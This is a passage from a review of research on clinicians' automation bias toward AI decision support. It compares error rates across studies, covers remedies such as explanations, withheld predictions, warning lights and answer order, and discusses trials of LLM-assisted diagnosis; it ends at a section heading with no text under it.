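Gaube and colleagues' experiment supports them, because wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount whichever label it carried. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the labels, and reading X-rays is a different task from working through a written case. A trial could settle the question by giving some doctors the same false paragraph under a colleague's name and others no advice.

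Bias would also require the doctors to have trusted the model more than it deserved. They had some reason to trust it, because with the unaltered recommendations, doctors chose the right diagnosis nine times out of ten. It was reasonable for a doctor who expected advice of that quality to follow it, even though the researchers had made it less reliable. This evidence doesn't justify the term "automation bias" in the paper's title.

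But the objection is mostly about the name. Even if doctors follow false statements from software only as readily as a colleague's, software could mislead them far more often, because doctors ask colleagues about a few difficult patients, whereas a program may comment on every one. A fault in a widely used model can also appear in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's misconception affects only one. The trial still shows that these doctors failed to catch the errors even after a course in critical evaluation.

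### Specialists who answered first

Results are very different when specialists answer before they see the advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years' experience on average, to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each answer, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five lesions, which they picked at random.

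In this experiment, under-reliance was a much bigger problem than over-reliance. The dermatologists gave up 82 of 569 correct first answers (14%) after wrong advice, and corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong ones (10%) after right advice. They kept the other 1,245 wrong answers, about 15 times the number of correct answers they gave up. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The scoring slightly understates how much the dermatologists followed the advice. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 38 on a malignant lesion had taken some of the advice, but the final answer still counted as wrong. Even so, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer on average.

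*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) surveyed 50 GPs online, asking them to judge skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with it. GPs with some knowledge of dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

Pathologists fell somewhere in between. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts estimated each percentage unaided and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from a real AI. The researchers didn't need to plant errors because the AI, though highly accurate on about half the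 images, was substantially wrong on the rest.

The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, an expert's correct first estimate became wrong after a wrong prediction, which the researchers regard as the purest form of automation bias. In another 29 readings, a correct prediction led an expert to correct a mistake. The AI therefore moved more readings to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

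The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 against 0.55). Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error. The experts also moved towards the AI when its prediction was poor, though by less, which is better evidence of a problem.

The experts also did half the readings against a ten-second countdown. The attention and effort accounts of automation bias predict that busy people accept more wrong advice. Correct estimates were overturned 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it, and across all the readings the experts relied more on the AI when they were timed. These results somewhat favour the two accounts, but 19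 cases in each condition are too few to be conclusive.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommendation

Most of these experiments tested doctors, although nurses also use decision support. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

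Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). They also rated the wrong recommendations about three-quarters of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense of which ones were bad, even though they often accepted them. The study collected no answers made without the advice. It also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which slightly lowers the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations and raises the rejection rate for right ones.

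Participants accepted half of the wrong advice, but they still made the right choice 66% of the time. This was much better than the system alone, since accepting all of its advice would have made them right only 48% of the time.

The same behaviour would be a disadvantage with a more accurate system. To improve on a system that is 90% accurate, a clinician needs to reject wrong advice at nine times the rate of right advice, but the participants rejected it at only about three times the rate. Clinicians might reject less advice from a system that was usually right, but this pilot can't show whether they would.

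### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in most of these studies never learn what happened to the patient. In real practice, clinicians often do, and they might learn from bad results to distrust a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

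The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, which had 118, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients with "high" label | Patients with "low" label | Correct rating |
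|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of that group should have recovered, against 48% of the "low" group. A physician who noticed only which group did better would have concluded that the AI was correct. To see the mistake, physicians had to compare treated patients between the two groups, and then do the same for untreated patients. The average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, so they had very little data for the second comparison.

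In the second experiment, patients in both groups recovered at the same rate whether or not they were treated, so the physicians had less of an excuse. The average physician treated about 11 of the "low" patients and left 19 untreated, enough to get at least a hint that the drug made no difference. Yet the physicians rated its effectiveness at 47 for those patients and 68 for the others.

The second experiment also shows that trust in the AI can't be the whole explanation. The physicians thought a useless drug worked reasonably well for both groups, whereas simply believing the labels might have led them to rate it slightly better for one. Psychologists call this kind of false belief an illusion of causality, and it tends to arise when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI.

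They also acknowledge another reading of the results. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing about the disease. They were not told how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it, and they might have been more sceptical if warned that it was experimental. Deferring to the AI at the start was sensible, but it is harder to defend how participants still ignored the outcomes in their ratings after 60 patients.

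### Why the rates differ

The rates in these experiments range from 7% to 90%, partly because the researchers calculated them differently. Some divided the losses by the number of correct first answers that the wrong advice could have overturned. The pathology study divided them by all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Rates for three of the studies can be calculated the second way.

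| | Correct first answers that wrong advice overturned | The same losses as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | 174 of 322 (54%) | 174 of 5,439 (3.2%) |
| Skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) | 82 of 569 (14%) | 82 of 5,352 (1.5%) |
| Tumour cells (Rosbach and colleagues) | – | 38 of 560 (6.8%) |

Measured on the same scale, the pathologists' rate is about twice as high as the eardrum study's, although the reported figures are 7% and 54%. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% for this kind of error, which also can't be compared directly with the 54%.

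Some of these changes would have happened without the advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) had clinicians diagnose ear images before and after seeing a real AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first diagnosis agreed with the AI, so disagreement with the AI can't have caused the change. The pathologists gave their two estimates two weeks apart, and the same person may estimate 27% one day and 23% another. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how often answers change on their own.

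The share of wrong advice also determines whether a study reports a benefit or a loss. If correct advice raises accuracy by *G* points, wrong advice lowers it by *L* points, and a share *e* of the advice is wrong, then:

net change in accuracy = (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*

For the dermatologists, *G* was about 3 and *L* about 7. With 5 wrong answers in 24, the formula gives a gain of about 1 point, as the study found. If more than 30% of the advice had been wrong, they would have done worse with the AI than without it. If only 5% had been wrong, they would have gained about 2.5 points.

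This assumes that *G* and *L* don't change with the error rate, which is doubtful if participants grow more watchful when errors are common. Sánchez notes that the 30% error rate in Dratsch's mammography experiment was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Such an experiment probably overstates the total damage from wrong advice in practice, but it may understate how often clinicians accept any given wrong answer.

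The results also depend on how hard the errors are to catch, which researchers control when they choose where to put them. Gaube and colleagues found the largest gaps on X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. Küper and colleagues placed their errors at random, so some probably fell on lesions that any dermatologist would recognise. Real systems are unlikely to err at random. If they tend to fail on images that are also hard for people, randomly planted errors will be easier to catch than real ones. The pathology study avoided this problem by using a real system's own mistakes, but researchers who do this can't decide how many errors there will be.

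Expertise usually protects people against wrong advice, though how much depends on the measure. In the eardrum study, wrong advice cut the accuracy of participants with at least 11 years' experience from 56% to 36%, and that of medical students from 35% to 17%. The students lost half of their correct answers and the experienced doctors about a third, but the experienced doctors lost slightly more in percentage points because they started with more correct answers. The dermatologists probably resisted wrong advice partly because of their expertise and partly because they had answered before seeing it. Comparing them with the GPs can't separate the two effects, because the studies used different lesions, tools and scoring.

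None of these decisions affected a patient. Participants could not harm anyone or be sued, which may have made them quicker to accept an answer. With a real patient they might check more carefully, and they could repeat the examination, order another test or telephone a colleague. But they would also have other patients waiting, which could leave less time for checking. Because some of these differences favor more checking and others less, the results can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict what happens in a clinic. The experiments are better suited to comparing two versions of the same task, such as advice with and without an explanation, because participants in both versions face the same artificial conditions.

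## Experiments that change how the advice is given

A hospital can change how its software presents advice. It can add explanations, hide doubtful answers, attach warnings, or withhold every answer until the clinician has given their own. These changes are usually meant to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, but they may also make clinicians reject correct advice or miss something they would have noticed alone, so a fair test has to count those errors too.

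### Explaining the answer

An experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested whether image explanations help clinicians recognize a model's bad reasoning. For example, if a heat map shows that software diagnosed pneumonia by relying on a corner of the X-ray outside the lungs, the clinician has a reason to ignore the diagnosis. Clinicians saw predictions from deliberately biased models, with and without explanations. The biased predictions made them less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this harm.

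*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its answers came with explanations. Greater trust helps patients only if clinicians place it in correct answers.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured trust in AI advice by asking 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI's help. The AI classified 10 of the 12 images each person saw correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from an LLM.

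| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if explanations make people more willing to follow an answer but no better at judging it. Written explanations did better overall only because five in six of the AI's answers were right. If they helped and hurt at the same rates, they would do worse than the answer alone if the AI were wrong about more than 42% of the images.

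The LLM's job was to justify the AI's answer, not to check it. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the LLM's explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the explanation.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing in the name of the disease in a photograph. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised that by about 26 percentage points and the written explanation by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. The AI's wrong answers barely changed the physicians' accuracy, so Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resist its errors.

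The physicians had very few correct initial answers, however, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. If half of them diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer, they saw about 190 wrong predictions in total, and at 11.5% accuracy they would have been right about only 22 of those images at first. Even if wrong advice had overturned half of those 22 correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by only six points. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience helps, because the students did the same task and followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

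Written explanations did help the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who can tell which of their diagnoses are doubtful knows when to order a biopsy or call a dermatologist, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy in diagnosing from photographs.

### Showing the sources

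A clinician can do little to check an explanation generated by the model alone. An AI agent can also show the results from the software tools it used, such as the guidelines it found and the calculations it ran. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. With tools, it searched the guidelines, found that adenosine can cause dangerous airway spasm in people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor who saw those steps could open the guideline and confirm the risk in a minute.

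Three physicians reviewed 315 such cases, drawn from examinations, textbooks and similar sources. They compared answers from OpenAI's o3 with tools, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o. They judged the tool-using version's reasoning trustworthy in 84% of the cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, they most often complained that it was circular, which also made it slow to read.

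The physicians then ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted first place as trust and anything lower as distrust. By that measure, the physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from the version with tools and distrusted 4.6% of its right ones. For the version without tools, they trusted 27.4% of the wrong answers and distrusted 52.9% of the right ones.

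These rates measure reliance less well than they seem to. The physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so the method produces some "over-reliance" whatever they think. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as distrusted. The version with tools came first on nearly all the cases it got right, so much of the 52.9% may be correct answers ranked below another correct answer. The tools also made the model more accurate (about 110 cases right, against about 70), so the physicians may have been responding to better answers as well as visible evidence.

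Even so, they ranked about 49 wrong answers first, even though the steps and sources were visible. Nobody treated a patient or gave an independent diagnosis in this study, so it can't show whether visible sources would have changed a decision. An experiment could test that by giving two groups of clinicians the same answers, some right and some wrong, and showing only one group the sources. It should also record who opens the sources, because a citation may reassure people who never read the source it cites.

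### Hiding answers that may be wrong

If clinicians can't spot wrong advice, the system could withhold answers that are likely to be wrong and notify the clinician that it has done so. This is called selective prediction. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation. They collect clinicians' unaided answers and the system's answers to the same cases, then use the clinicians' answers wherever the system would have withheld its own. This assumes that clinicians who know the system has withheld an answer will decide exactly as they would without the system.

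*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from 45 real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes with different treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have any combination of these causes or none, so each case required three separate decisions. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100.

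Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was marked to be withheld. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones. The results below cover only the decisions with marked predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
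|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(Separate statistical models produced the three rows, so the error rates don't combine exactly into the accuracy figures.)

Withholding the AI's advice removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed 42% of the needed treatments when advice was withheld, compared with 31% when they worked alone. A simulation would have predicted 31% in both cases. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition, because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous in a severe infection.

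Suppose the screen gives heart failure a score of 85 and COPD a score of 20, and shows that the model defers on pneumonia. Without AI, the clinician would have to consider all three causes, but this screen already offers one good explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and the clinician may stop there even though the patient also has pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that the displayed causes come to mind more easily than the hidden one. They also suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the disease was absent. Everyone in the withholding group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so if the second suggestion is right, a clear instruction was not enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

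The message also seems to have made the cases feel harder. Clinicians' average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all the predictions and 1.27 with some withheld. One alternative is to hide every prediction for a patient whenever one is doubtful, so that a partial list can't steer the clinician. In a wildlife conservation task that Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding did reduce the harm from its errors. In medicine, this approach would hide the good predictions along with the bad one.

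Training might be another way to reduce the missed treatments. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the share missed was only 2 percentage points higher with withholding than without AI, while among those who hadn't, it was 13 points higher. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. Fatigue may also explain part of the overall rise, because everyone did the cases without AI first.

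The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used each patient's true diagnosis to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the hidden set. A real system doesn't have the true diagnosis, so it has to use something like its own confidence.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and hides the 200 with the lowest confidence. Of those 200, 60 might be wrong and the other 140 (70%) correct. Clinicians would lose more correct advice than they did in the experiment. They would also still see the other 40 wrong predictions, and might trust them more than before because they know the system hides low-confidence predictions.

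### Adding a warning light

Clinicians can be shown AI advice with a warning about how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in the use of AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Similar errors had lowered scores by about 14 points in the group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

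Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical tests, and each recommendation came with a percentage and a coloured light. A red light was a warning about the AI's advice, whereas in Penda's clinics in Nairobi a red alert is a criticism of the clinician's plan.

The colour came from other AI ratings. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the plan was for three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in each recommendation. The software would average the three ratings and compare the result with ChatGPT's usual accuracy:

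- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if all three models were 100% confident

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60, 70 and 80 (average 70) would turn the light red, and ratings of 90, 95 and 100 (average 95) would turn it orange.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be trivial or about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those. Some of it may instead have come from doctors trusting the sound recommendations more, which would also be useful but would not reduce automation bias.

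The benchmark score in the warning raises or lowers a doctor's trust in every recommendation equally, so it can't help the doctor tell a good one from a bad one. The other part of the warning, the light, can do that, but only if the three models detect the error.

The models may not detect an error that they share. Suppose each model misses one error in five. If their failures were independent, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they always failed on the same cases, for example because they were trained on the same out-of-date guideline, they would all miss it 20% of the time. If all three then rated a wrong recommendation 95, the light would turn orange, as it would for most correct recommendations. If all three ratings indicated certainty, the light would turn green, and the doctor would probably be worse off than with no light.

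The researchers introduced the trial's errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, so an LLM rater was unlikely to share those errors, and one that could solve the case itself had a fair chance of spotting them. In a clinic, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. GPT-5.1, one of the three planned raters, had also produced the recommendations, so it would be grading its own mistakes. A rater that used different information, such as a program that checks the drug list against the patient's allergies, would be less likely to repeat an error than another LLM with similar training.

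Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also made a red light more informative than it would usually be. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, about 89% of red lights in the trial would mark real errors. With software that is right 90% of the time, only 47% would. A doctor who had checked several false alarms might start to ignore the colour, and a single 75-minute session is too short to show whether that happens.

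### Who answers first

Either the advice or the clinician's own first answer can act as an anchor, so the order in which they come may matter.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving doctors the AI's advice before they answered with giving it afterwards. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. Others answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could produce a table that set its diagnoses beside the doctor's, marked where they agreed, and criticised each one.

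| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gap between the two orders could easily be chance. Doctors who saw the AI first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most for the patient, and that difference is less likely to be chance. Revising an answer after seeing the AI raised scores on those parts in 36% of the cases and lowered them in 8%.

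These results favour showing the AI's answer first, but the AI was very good at these cases and the researchers added no errors to its advice. If an adviser outscores the doctors by 12 points, anything that makes them follow it more closely will raise their scores. The trial can't show what happens to patients when the AI is confidently wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case by itself before considering the doctor's answers. To test whether it did, they checked 29 cases from each group to see if the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a doctor had proposed. It did in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

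If the model receives the doctor's view before it answers, its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right, as with the models that accepted false claims. The software could avoid this by sending the case to the model before the doctor types anything, storing the answer, and showing it later.

In the same experiment with skin photographs, Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Everyone diagnosed each image twice. Some diagnosed it alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for physicians and the public.

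Seeing the AI's advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if the only images they got right were ones the AI also got right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu describes the deference in this group as "particularly strong".

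The evidence for that is weak. The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is about four people. The measure can also count physicians as deferring when they ignored the AI, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time without it would get two difficult images wrong 78% of the time. This affects both orders, so comparing them is still informative, but the finding needs to be tested in a larger trial with easier images.

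Neither experiment found a clear difference in overall accuracy, as would be expected if the gains and losses from showing the AI's advice first roughly cancel. Suppose showing it first adds 4 percentage points of accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the clinician gains 1.6 points overall (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20). If it is wrong 25% of the time, the clinician loses 2 points. The better order therefore depends on how accurate the AI is for the patients in question, and on whether its errors do more harm than the errors it prevents would have done.

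### Making clinicians commit to an answer

Designers can go further and withhold the advice until the clinician has recorded an answer or waited for a while. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. Everett and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested them outside medicine. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's answers did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

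Everett and colleagues' trial provides the best evidence of how much longer doctors take when they must answer before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors who had to do this averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which is harder to attribute to chance. An extra 92 seconds would lengthen the typical 11-minute consultation at Penda's clinics by about a seventh, and would add 46 minutes to the day of a clinician who sees 30 patients. Some of that time goes to the doctor's own reasoning, though, which the delay is meant to prompt.

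Those six participants were all in the group that had to answer first, and they made up 14% of it. Some had pasted the case into the AI without their own answers, even though a researcher was available throughout the session. A doctor with patients waiting would have more reason to skip the step, or to type "unsure" and move on.

The participants didn't seem to resent answering first. About 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they were paid volunteers for a study of AI, and each followed the routine for only an hour.

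Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment answered first, then kept nine in ten of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice. Everett's doctors were more flexible. Fourteen of those who answered first never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required steps, but all fourteen changed something after reading its analysis. The dermatologists saw only a rating on a scale, while Everett's doctors saw arguments for and against each diagnosis. Those arguments may have given them better reasons to change their minds, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

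A hospital could limit the burden by requiring a first answer from clinicians only for grave decisions, such as withdrawing a ventilator. It should choose those decisions in advance, by type. If the hospital requested an independent answer only when the software's confidence was low, clinicians would soon learn what the request meant, and the request could sway them much as the message "the model defers to you" did.

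### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it reduced | Error it increased, or might | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and similar images | None clearly | Acceptance of wrong answers, among the public | Moderate that they are no reliable protection |
| Written explanations | Misplaced confidence, among physicians | Acceptance of wrong answers, among the public | Moderate for the public. Weak for physicians, who had few right answers to lose |
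| Visible steps and sources | Possibly rejection of right answers | Possibly unearned trust in cited sources | Very weak: three physicians ranked answers |
| Withholding doubtful predictions | Unneeded treatment | Missed treatment, compared with no AI | Moderate: 259 clinicians, but the researchers used known diagnoses to choose what to hide |
| Warning light | Lower diagnostic scores when half the advice is wrong | Possibly false reassurance, if the raters share the error | Promising but limited: one randomised trial with 72 doctors |
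| AI answers first | Wrong final diagnoses and poor next steps, with a very accurate AI | Probably deference to wrong answers | Moderate for the benefit, weak for the harm |
| Clinician answers first | Probably deference to wrong answers | Possibly clinging to a wrong first answer. Also takes longer | Weak in medicine, stronger outside it |

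## Trials with a system's own advice, in simulation and in clinics

Studies with planted errors show how clinicians respond to bad advice, but a hospital deciding whether to install a system also needs to know whether its clinicians will do better with it overall. To test this, researchers leave the system's advice unaltered, so that mistakes are as common and as hard to spot as they would be in practice. Many of these trials with LLMs have used written cases, but a few have involved real patients.

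### Doctors who scored below the model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer.

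The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 may have raised scores slightly, lowered them slightly or made no difference. When the researchers put the same cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors got worse answers from the model because they wrote worse prompts. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting. Of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4, 16 had never used an LLM or had used one less than once a month. Everett and colleagues later gave doctors a version of GPT-4 with the instructions already written, and those doctors scored within 2 to 5 points of the model's score. That fits the prompting explanation, though their system differed in other ways.

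The doctors may also have disregarded good answers, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment often did. The scores can't show whether this happened. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

Part of the model's lead may also reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses. A missing entry earned no points, just like a wrong one. An LLM fills in every box within seconds, but a doctor working against the clock may leave out a finding that seems too obvious to write down.

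The same group then tested decisions about how to manage a patient's care in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors worked through five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time, because a doctor who thinks for longer may write a better plan without any help. Advice on management may also be easier to use than advice on diagnosis, because a doctor can add a forgotten blood test to a plan without giving anything up but has to abandon their own diagnosis to accept a different one. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that even in this study, doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

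GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores don't describe what doctors could achieve with a current one. A better model would give doctors more room to improve, but in the diagnostic trial, doctors gained little from access to a model that scored much higher than they did.

### What the combined evidence adds

Single trials with 50 or 100 doctors give imprecise results, so it helps to combine them. A meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and co-workers covers 15 studies of LLM-assisted diagnosis, with 498 doctors, and found that assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points when they planned their diagnostic trial, so the average benefit would be about 3 points on their scale, which makes their 2-point result fairly typical.

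Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed a wider range of tasks. In studies that compared all three arrangements, clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone. LLMs improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. A note can therefore be rated more complete and still contain mistakes, which matters for any trial that uses notes to assess care. Only three studies measured time. Their average difference was 0.4 minutes, but the true difference could be more than four minutes in either direction. Bokov and colleagues add that the studies in this and another 2026 meta-analysis have a substantial risk of bias, and that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

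The best-known study comparing human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covers 106 experiments in many fields. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. "Worsened" here means that the pair did worse than the model alone, though it could still have done better than the person alone, as in the earlier example of a clinician who improves from 820 correct decisions to 890 with a system that would have got 900.

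The same arithmetic explains the pattern if the person makes the final decision but is only modestly able to tell good advice from bad. A person who is better than the model will usually be right to overrule it, and can still occasionally learn from it something they had missed.

HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health information forum, quotes an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output with the case than when they judged the case before seeing it, as would be expected if the systems were usually right.

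### A safety net in Nairobi

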